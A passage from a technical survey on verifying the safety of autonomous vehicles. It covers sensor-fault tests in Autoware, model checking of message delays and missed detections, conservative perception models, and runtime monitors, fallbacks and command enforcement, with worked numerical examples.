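Noisy gyroscope data are worse than no data. If the data stop, the filter continues using the map, whereas noise turns the estimated heading the wrong way between map corrections. For the laser scanner, losing the data is worse. Noise made the van stop, but when the data stopped entirely, Autoware kept driving until it hit something. Stopping the van when no scans arrive seems an obvious repair, but the study did not test it.

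Most of these results rest on very few runs. With ten completed runs under positioning faults, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The camera and traffic-light detection did not work in the Autoware version tested, so the tests provide no evidence about camera faults.

### Does the policy survive a missing car?

In both simulation studies, the software is sometimes unaware of a nearby vehicle. In Autoware, losing the laser scanner hides all vehicles from the software at once, and the van crashed every time. In the junction tests, a single missing car raised the collision rate from about 1.3% to 6.4%, an average that again includes many runs in which nothing was missing.

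The collision rate also depended on which car the fault involved. For missed detections and phantoms together, collisions rose to about 7% when the fault involved the first car and 6% for the second, but fell to about 0.3% for the third. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this to the particular speeds and starting positions. A test that removed only the third car would have suggested that missed detections are harmless.

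VerifCar's model assumes perfect sensors, so it cannot represent a vehicle failing to detect another. An engineer could add this fault with one flag for each pair of vehicles. While the flag is set, one vehicle's policy would leave the other out of its search for conflicts. An optional transition would set the flag for up to k decisions in a row.

The start of Scenario 1 gives an idea of the result. B drives at 35 m/s, 45 m behind A, which keeps to 20 m/s. Suppose B does not detect A, accelerates at 3 m/s² for t seconds, and then brakes at 5 m/s² without changing lanes. The closing speed grows to 15 + 3t, so B avoids a collision if

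15t + 1.5t² + (15 + 3t)²/10 < 45.

The first two terms are the distance B gains on A while accelerating, and the last is the distance it gains while braking. The condition holds for t up to about 0.86 s, so with ten decisions a second, B can miss A at most eight times in a row.

A model checker could find this threshold for every starting moment and every order of messages, and could include lane changes. A simulator would have to find the right moment by chance or use a selection method such as DriveFI's. But the model cannot show whether nine misses in a row ever happen on a road, because that depends on the perception software, which the model leaves out.

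Simulators can include the perception software, but not all do. Matos and colleagues ran Autoware's perception software on simulated laser scans. Nascimento and colleagues took positions from the simulator and added noise, so their missed cars are artificial, like those created by setting a flag in a timed automaton. Their results show how the control module reacts to a missed car, but learning how often the perception software misses one would require a separate test. Full driving software also tracks objects from frame to frame, so it does not immediately lose a car that the detector misses once.

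### Measured detection errors in a checkable model

An engineer can measure how often a detector misses an object and put that rate into a model. If the measured rate is too low, the model checker's proof of safety applies to a system with a better detector than the real one. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each measured rate with a range wide enough to contain the true one.

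The example is an emergency braking system in a car that approaches a stationary obstacle. If the detector recognises the obstacle, the controller brakes lightly, fully or not at all, depending on the time-to-collision and a second warning value. If the detector misses it, the car does not brake in that time step. The car is safe if it always stays more than 5 m from the obstacle.

The detection model starts from a set of recorded cases, each with the car's true state and a note of whether the detector recognised the obstacle. Cleaveland and colleagues then take three steps:

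1. They divide the possible states into bins, for example by distance.
2. For each bin, they calculate a confidence interval for the probability of detection. They use the Clopper–Pearson method, whose intervals are never less reliable than stated.
3. They widen each interval, because the detector may do better at one end of a bin than at the other. To estimate the difference, they fit a smooth curve (a logistic regression) to all the data and take its highest minus its lowest value within the bin.

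The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model with fixed time steps in which transitions have ranges of probabilities. Cleaveland and colleagues combine it with a model of the controller and the car. The model checker PRISM then calculates the lowest and highest probabilities that the car stays safe over all values in the ranges.

To check the method against a known truth, they also used an artificial detector that recognises the obstacle with probability

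1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35)))

at a distance of x metres. This is 18% at 50 m, 50% at 35 m and 82% at 20 m.

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 recorded cases from this detector, spread evenly over 100 m, and groups them into ten 10 m bins. To be 95% confident that all ten intervals are right, the engineer needs 99.5% confidence in each, because the chances of error add up. If the detector recognises the obstacle in 50 of the 100 cases between 30 and 40 m, the interval is about 36–64%. The curve falls by 24 percentage points over this bin, so the interval is widened by that much on each side, to 12–88%.

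Smaller bins need less widening but contain fewer cases. With 50 bins of 2 m, the curve falls by only 5 points between 34 and 36 m. But that bin contains just 20 cases, and each interval needs a confidence of 99.9%. If the detector recognises the obstacle in half of the 20 cases, the interval is about 16–84%, and the final range is 11–89%, slightly wider than before. Only more data would make the range much narrower.

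Cleaveland and colleagues tested the artificial detector with a car that starts 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The calculated safety range contained the actual safety probability for every bin width they tried. Without the third step, it did so only for very small bins. They also applied the method to a real object detector, YOLO11, in CARLA, and report that the method's estimates were conservative there too, unlike those of simpler methods.

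### What the guarantee depends on

The method comes with a proof that, at the chosen confidence level, the true safety probability lies within the calculated range. The proof assumes that the third step widens each interval by at least as much as the detection probability actually varies within the bin.

The smooth curve ensures this only if the real detector's performance also varies smoothly with distance. Suppose a detector works well at most distances but always fails between 24 and 25 m. These failures lower the average for the 20 to 30 m bin by only about a tenth, and the fitted curve hardly changes. The range would stay well above zero, although the true probability of detection at 24.5 m is zero. Cleaveland and colleagues write that the condition largely held in their case studies, and leave a theoretical investigation to future work.

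The recorded cases must also come from the conditions in which the car will drive, because a guarantee based on data from sunny days does not extend to fog. The models of the car and its controller must be conservative as well, which is easier because engineers know the equations.

The model can also underestimate the chance of repeated misses, because it assumes each detection depends only on the car's current state and multiplies the probabilities of successive misses. If a detector misses a car 10% of the time, the calculated chance of nine misses in a row is one in a billion. On a real road, whatever hid the car in one frame is often still there in the next. If one drive in ten takes place in fog so thick that the detector never works, the average miss rate is also about 10%, but nine misses in a row happen on every foggy drive. An engineer could add the weather or the previous detection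 to the model's state, but this would require more bins and leave fewer recorded cases in each.

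## Monitoring a running vehicle

A model-checked policy is safe only as long as the model's assumptions hold. Arcile and colleagues designed VerifCar to search every possible message delay within the range that the engineer enters. If the range is 30 to 40 ms and a message takes 60 ms on the road, the vehicle is in a situation that the search did not cover.

A runtime monitor is a program that checks such assumptions while the vehicle drives. If an assumption fails, the vehicle switches to a fallback, a simpler behaviour that should be safe without it. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, call this combination of detection and recovery runtime assurance.

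A monitor follows only the run in progress, so it has no state space to search, but it cannot observe future events. *Monitoring Real-Time Systems under Parametric Delay* (Fränzle, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses three verdicts: satisfied, violated and inconclusive. For the rule "every message arrives within 40 ms of sending", the verdict can only be violated or inconclusive, because a later message could still be late.

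### A monitor for the 40 ms limit

The monitor for one neighbour can be a small timed automaton with one clock, x:

- In the location Idle, the monitor waits for the neighbour to transmit. It then resets x to zero and moves to Waiting.
- In Waiting, it returns to Idle if the message arrives while x ≤ 40.
- A transition from Waiting to Alarm has the guard x > 40, and Waiting has the invariant x ≤ 41.

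The invariant forces the alarm by 41 ms. With the guard x ≥ 40 and the invariant x ≤ 40, a message that arrived at exactly 40 ms could still set off the alarm.

In a model, the monitor can synchronise with the transmission, but on the road the receiver cannot observe when its neighbour transmits. It could measure the time between arrivals, which is normally 90 to 110 ms. A longer interval proves that something is wrong. But if every message takes 60 ms to arrive, the messages still arrive 100 ms apart, so this monitor never raises an alarm.

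A better method is for the sender to write the transmission time into each message. The receiver can then calculate the delay and predict the next transmission, so it also detects messages that never arrive. The two vehicles must agree on the time, but Henry, Jéron and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties* that local clocks cannot be perfectly synchronised. Their algorithm determines when a monitor can safely give a verdict despite imprecise times.

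If a message must arrive within 40 ms and the two clocks differ by at most 2 ms, a measured delay above 42 ms proves the message was late, and one of 38 ms or less proves it was on time. An alarm threshold of 42 ms may miss a message that took 44 ms, while a threshold of 38 ms may trigger an alarm for one that took only 37 ms.

The engineer can avoid both errors by checking the policy with delays of up to 44 ms and setting the threshold at 42 ms. Every delay above 44 ms then causes an alarm, and no delay of 40 ms or less does. Checking the wider range takes little extra time, because Scenario 1 is quick to search even with much longer delays.

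### Checking the fallback under the same fault

Suppose the fallback is to brake at 5 m/s² and broadcast a message about it. The alarm follows the missed transmission by at most 41 ms, and the next decision follows the alarm by at most 100 ms, so braking starts within 141 ms of the missed transmission.

Suppose another car follows 20 m behind, with both at 30 m/s. As in the earlier example of a late brake message, the rear car brakes only in response to messages. If the message arrives, the rear car starts to brake at most 140 ms after the front car, so it loses at most 4.2 m of its gap and stops at least 15.8 m behind.

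But the fallback runs only when a message fails to arrive, and the same interference may also block the brake message. If it does, the rear car continues at 30 m/s. The gap between the cars shrinks by 2.5t² metres in t seconds, so they collide after about 2.8 s.

Whether the model checker finds this crash depends on k, the number of message losses the model allows. With k = 1, the only loss is the one that sets off the alarm, so the brake message always gets through and the checker reports that the fallback is safe. With k = 2, the brake message can be lost too, and the checker finds the crash.

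Working sensors could prevent this crash, but they would help less if the fallback were to abort a lane change.

Some systems check their last-resort manoeuvre less strictly than their other manoeuvres. In the driving software that *AutoAgent0* (2026) presents, the vehicle carries out a recovery manoeuvre only if it passes verification. If none passes, the vehicle brakes conservatively, and this braking does not have to meet the verification threshold.

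### Autoware's controller node

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) combines a proof with monitoring for the controller node of Autoware, the open-source driving system from the sensor-failure tests. The node receives a planned trajectory as a list of waypoints, each with a position, a heading and a speed, and outputs a steering angle and an acceleration about every 30 ms.

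The model describes how the vehicle approaches one waypoint. If the waypoint is x metres ahead and y metres to the left, the arc that leads to it has the curvature

k = 2y / (x² + y²).

For a waypoint 10 m ahead and 1 m to the left, k is about 0.02 per metre, which is a circle with a radius of about 50 m. In the model, the controller may choose any curvature and acceleration that satisfy certain conditions. The model therefore includes everything Autoware does, as long as Autoware's commands satisfy the same conditions. Steering and speed change continuously, so Ishii used a hybrid model and proved two properties with the proof assistant KeYmaera X:

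- *Safety*: the waypoint always stays within a narrow band around the vehicle's arc, and whenever the vehicle is within a distance ε of the waypoint, its speed is in the target range.
- *Liveness*: as long as the vehicle is moving and the waypoint is ahead, some sequence of commands brings the vehicle within ε of it at a speed in the target range.

Neither property concerns other vehicles, and Ishii leaves collision avoidance to future work.

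Monitoring must check whether Autoware meets the proof's conditions on the starting state, steering and acceleration. The acceleration must lie between −1.5 and 1.5 m/s², and enough road must remain to reach the target speed. For example, a car travelling at 5 m/s that must be going at least 7.2 m/s at the waypoint needs about 9 m of road before it.

Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, each in a simple simulator and in AWSIM, which models the vehicle in more detail. A script divided the recorded drives into stretches that each lead to one waypoint, about 2,700 in the simple simulator and 2,000 in AWSIM. In the results below, a vehicle reaches a waypoint if it comes within 0.2 m of it at a speed within 0.8 m/s of the target:

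| Result for one stretch | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting condition not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| All conditions met, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All conditions met, waypoint missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Later condition violated, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Later condition violated, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The vehicle never missed a waypoint while it met all the conditions. This result goes beyond the proof, which shows only that suitable commands exist, not that Autoware chooses them. However, stretches from the same drive can overlap, so the result is weaker evidence than thousands of independent trials would be.

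The vehicle violated the steering or acceleration condition in 6.8% of stretches in the simple simulator and 11.5% in AWSIM. Some violations came from accelerations of up to 2.5 m/s² in either direction, although the controller should limit its output to 1 m/s². About one violation in six in the simple simulator and about one in ten in AWSIM were false alarms, meaning the vehicle still reached the waypoint.

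These numbers depend strongly on the tolerances. If the vehicle has to come within 5 cm of the waypoint, violations rise to 27% in the simple simulator and 44% in AWSIM. If the speed may differ from the target by up to 3.2 m/s, the vehicle misses fewer waypoints, but three quarters of the violations in the simple simulator are false alarms.

The vehicle did not respond to these violations because the script analysed the drives only after they had ended. Ishii considers the checks fast enough to run during a drive but leaves a response to future work. The percentages count whole stretches, so they do not measure how much time a vehicle would have had between the violation and the missed waypoint.

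### Commands that are safe but ruin the trip

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested a monitor together with a fallback. Their monitor checks commands from a high-level planner, which can make a car skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted zone without any danger of a collision. A monitor that checks only distances and TTC would accept such commands.

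Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts the next H steps. For each step, it checks two things:

1. *Driving safety*: the distance to other vehicles, the TTC and the distance to the edge of the road must stay above their minimum values.
2. *Mission feasibility*: the car must still be able to pass the remaining checkpoints and reach its goal with the fuel it has left, without entering a restricted zone.

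If any step fails either check, the monitor rejects the command, and the car keeps to its lane and slows down instead.

Tsai and Hariri injected three kinds of fault into the planner's commands in a motorway simulator. The faulty commands made the car skip or delay a checkpoint, approach or enter a restricted zone, or waste so much time that it could not finish. Some faults lasted for the whole run, while others partly recovered. Each method went through 108 runs:

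| Method | Missions completed | Fault detection rate | Rate of restricted-zone violations | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Present mission state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Future driving safety only | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Simplex (a simpler controller takes over if driving becomes unsafe) | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Future driving safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

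The success rates have a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points, so the improvement from 44% to 73% is clear. In a smaller test with 36 runs per method, a learned driving policy issued the commands, and the full monitor raised the policy's success rate from 28% to 75%.

The monitor of the present mission state detected 41% of the faults and triggered about 30 fallbacks per run, but the car completed no more missions than without a monitor. Tsai and Hariri explain that the monitor often intervened only after the mission was in serious trouble. The length of the prediction matters for the same reason. Looking one step ahead gave a success rate of 52% and four steps gave 72%, but eight steps brought almost no further improvement.

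In runs without faults, the monitor also wrongly rejected 8% of feasible commands with four steps, 11% with six and 2% with eight. This uneven pattern is probably due to chance, since all the success rates in this test are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six runs per setting.

The fallback was the weakest part. Tsai and Hariri examined 30 failed runs with the full monitor, and in every one the fallback had started but did not prevent the failure. In 24 of them, the car also broke a driving-safety limit that the fallback is meant to enforce. Dense traffic contributed to 21 failures, and missing or late detection to only nine. A better fallback would therefore help more than a better monitor. A model checker could search for the traffic situations in which slowing down in the lane leads to a crash.

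### Correcting commands before a violation

Runtime enforcement intervenes less than a fallback, which replaces the normal policy for a while. It changes individual commands so that the vehicle never violates a stated property. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a cruise control system that must keep more than 10 m behind the car in front.

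The car in front drives at a steady 13.9 m/s. The controlled car starts 95 m behind it at 10 m/s and has a faulty controller that accelerates too much. Without enforcement, the gap eventually falls below 10 m. The enforcer checks each command against a hybrid automaton that permits different commands at different distances, and intervenes four times in 15 s:

| Time | Gap | Controller's command | What the enforcer does |
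|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 99 m | Accelerate | Delays the command by 0.29 s, until the gap exceeds 100 m |
| 5.22 s | 100 m | None | Inserts a command to hold the speed |
| 9 s | 79 m | Accelerate | Suppresses the command |
| 10.67 s | 70 m | None | Inserts a command to slow down |

Two of these corrections fall between the controller's commands, which come once a second. The published log of this run lists a gap of 9.15 m at 7 s, which would break the rule. Judging by the entries before and after it, this must be a misprint for 90.15 m.

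The enforcer acts much earlier than it needs to in this run. At 10.67 s, the car is closing the gap at 5.5 m/s, and braking at 3 m/s² would stop this within about 5 m, so the enforcer could have waited until the gap was about 15 m. But waiting too long can make a violation unavoidable. A car 11 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s needs almost 17 m to match the other's speed, so no command can keep the gap from falling below 10 m. Sarwar and colleagues therefore require that from every permitted state, some command leads to another permitted state.

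The enforcer took 4.67 ms per command on average, which is fast enough, but Sarwar and colleagues tested only this one sequence of commands. The enforcer also relies on a correct reading of the gap. In the Pisa platoon, where the reported gap stayed close to its target until the crash, the enforcer would not have intervened.

The method in *Enforcing Timing Properties in Motorway Traffic* (Bischopink, 2023) corrects plans even earlier, before any car acts on them. Each car has a timed specification, such as "close the gap from 21 to 15 m in exactly 5 s", and sends a roadside unit all the sequences of traffic states that would satisfy it. The unit combines the sequences from all the cars and looks for accelerations that achieve one of the combinations. It then tells each car what to do and when.

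In Bischopink's example of such a specification, the cars start at equal speed. The published solution accelerates the rear car at 0.75 m/s² for 4 s and then brakes it at 6 m/s² for 1 s. By the paper's equations, this closes the gap to 15 m after 4 s, which is too early. A constant 0.48 m/s² meets the specification exactly, although the paper claims that no single acceleration can. The error affects only the illustration, but it shows why an implementation, which Bischopink has not yet built, would be useful.

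If no combination works, the cars can still avoid a collision, because each has reserved enough road to stop in. This relies on the reservations being correct when the radio fails. A lost reply could leave a car waiting forever, because the published controller has no time limit on waiting for an answer. There may also be too many combinations to check in time. If five cars each propose ten sequences, the unit has 100,000 combinations to consider.

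### Monitoring or retuning the policy

VerifCar's wider lateral safety distance is a fix made before release, so it works from the start without fault detection, but it restricts the vehicle even on trips where nothing fails. A monitor leaves the normal policy unchanged until an alarm, so its main drawbacks are late detection and false alarms.

A monitor can tell whether a deadline was met only after it has passed. Yamaguchi and colleagues' tool therefore converts a rule about the next 40 ms into one about the last 40 ms and evaluates it 40 ms later. For a missing message, this delay is small. A car moving sideways at 1 m/s drifts only 14 cm in the 141 ms before the fallback starts. The tool can also warn earlier, because it calculates how far a signal is from its limit. If messages take 35, 37 and then 39 ms, the margin shrinks from 5 to 1 ms before any message is late. Yamaguchi and colleagues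 call this margin robustness, which is a third meaning of the word.

False alarms are a greater problem for the 40 ms monitor. If 1% of messages are late or lost, a neighbour that transmits ten times a second causes an alarm every 10 s on average. Most of these alarms would be correct but useless, since the next message arrives as normal. Waiting for two late messages in a row delays the alarm by 100 ms, but reduces the rate to about one alarm every 17 minutes if delays are independent. In practice alarms would be more frequent, because interference often lasts longer than one message.

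Unnecessary fallbacks can also cause harm. A car that brakes suddenly for no visible reason can surprise the driver behind it, so an engineer should check the fallback in ordinary traffic as well as under the fault.

The monitor can also be faulty. Its signals may arrive late, so that it attributes a delay in its own wiring to the vehicle. Fränzle and colleagues show that a monitor can sometimes reach a reliable verdict anyway. In their example, event *a* must happen within 10 ms, and event *b* must not happen within 20 ms. The monitor observes *a* at 17.3 ms and *b* at 27.1 ms. The vehicle meets the first requirement only if the signal for *a* took at least 7.3 ms, and the second only if the signal for *b* took less than 7.1 ms. If the delay varies by less than 0.2 ms between signals, these conditions cannot both hold, so the vehicle has violated at least one requirement, whatever the delay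 is. If the delay can vary by 0.3 ms, the verdict may remain inconclusive.

A crashed monitor is dangerous because it never raises an alarm, so the vehicle seems to be working properly. One remedy is to have the monitor send a regular signal to a separate component, which starts a fallback if the signal stops. The test equipment can fail in similar ways. Ishii first counted 41 of the AWSIM tasks as failures of the driving software, then found that the cause was probably a fault in the program that ran the experiments.

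Because the 40 ms monitor is a timed automaton, an engineer can add it to the traffic model and inject faults into it too. One optional transition could skip an alarm, another could raise a false alarm, and a third could crash the monitor. If the checker finds a collision that happens only when a message is lost and the monitor has crashed, the policy depends on the monitor. A wider safety distance might remove that collision, in which case the vehicle needs both the monitor and the wider distance.
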